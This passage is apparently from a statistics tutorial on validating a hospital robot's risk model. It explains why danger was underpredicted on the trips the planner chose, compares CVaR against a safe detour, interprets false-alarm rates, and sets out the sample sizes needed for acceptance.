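| Options rejected as dangerous | 50 | 50 | 15 |

The model appears very accurate on the held-out trips, but on the trips that the planner chose, dangerous events were ten times as common as predicted. If the model's probabilities were right, six or more such events would occur in only about one test in 25,000, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

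The difference is large enough to change the decision. Suppose the loss is 30 for a safe trip, 1,000 for a dangerous event, and always 60 for a detour. At α = 0.05, the predicted CVaR of the planner's trips is 49, which is better than the detour, but the realised CVaR is 224. Six events are too few for a precise estimate, but even the low end of the 95% range is about 100, still above the detour's 60. The reviewer should therefore reject the planner or restrict it to the detour.

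The model missed 12 of the 40 replayed disasters, or 30%, but with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 47%. It also predicted danger on six of the 40 safe trips. Lowering the alarm threshold would probably catch more disasters but also cause more false alarms.

In the last row, 35 of the 50 rejected options were harmless. This 70% is the share of rejections that were false alarms, not the share of harmless options that the model rejects. Suppose the planner considers 10,000 options, 100 of them dangerous. If the model rejects 70 of the dangerous options and 163 of the 9,900 harmless ones, 70% of its rejections are false alarms, even though it has rejected fewer than 2% of the harmless options. When disasters are rare, even a good model will raise mostly false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much time the robot loses by avoiding the harmless options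 that the model rejects.

Even 600 planner trips without a dangerous event would not have been enough for acceptance either, because the upper bound on the rate of such events would be 0.5% and the CVaR could still be as high as 127. The hospital would need about 1,940 trips without a dangerous event to show that the planner's routes have a lower CVaR than the detour.

If the developers retrain the model on the six dangerous events, it will probably predict them, and the planner will choose different routes. The 600 trips were made with the old planner, so the count of safe trips has to restart from zero. The developers also can't keep the six events in the replay test once they have trained the model on them.
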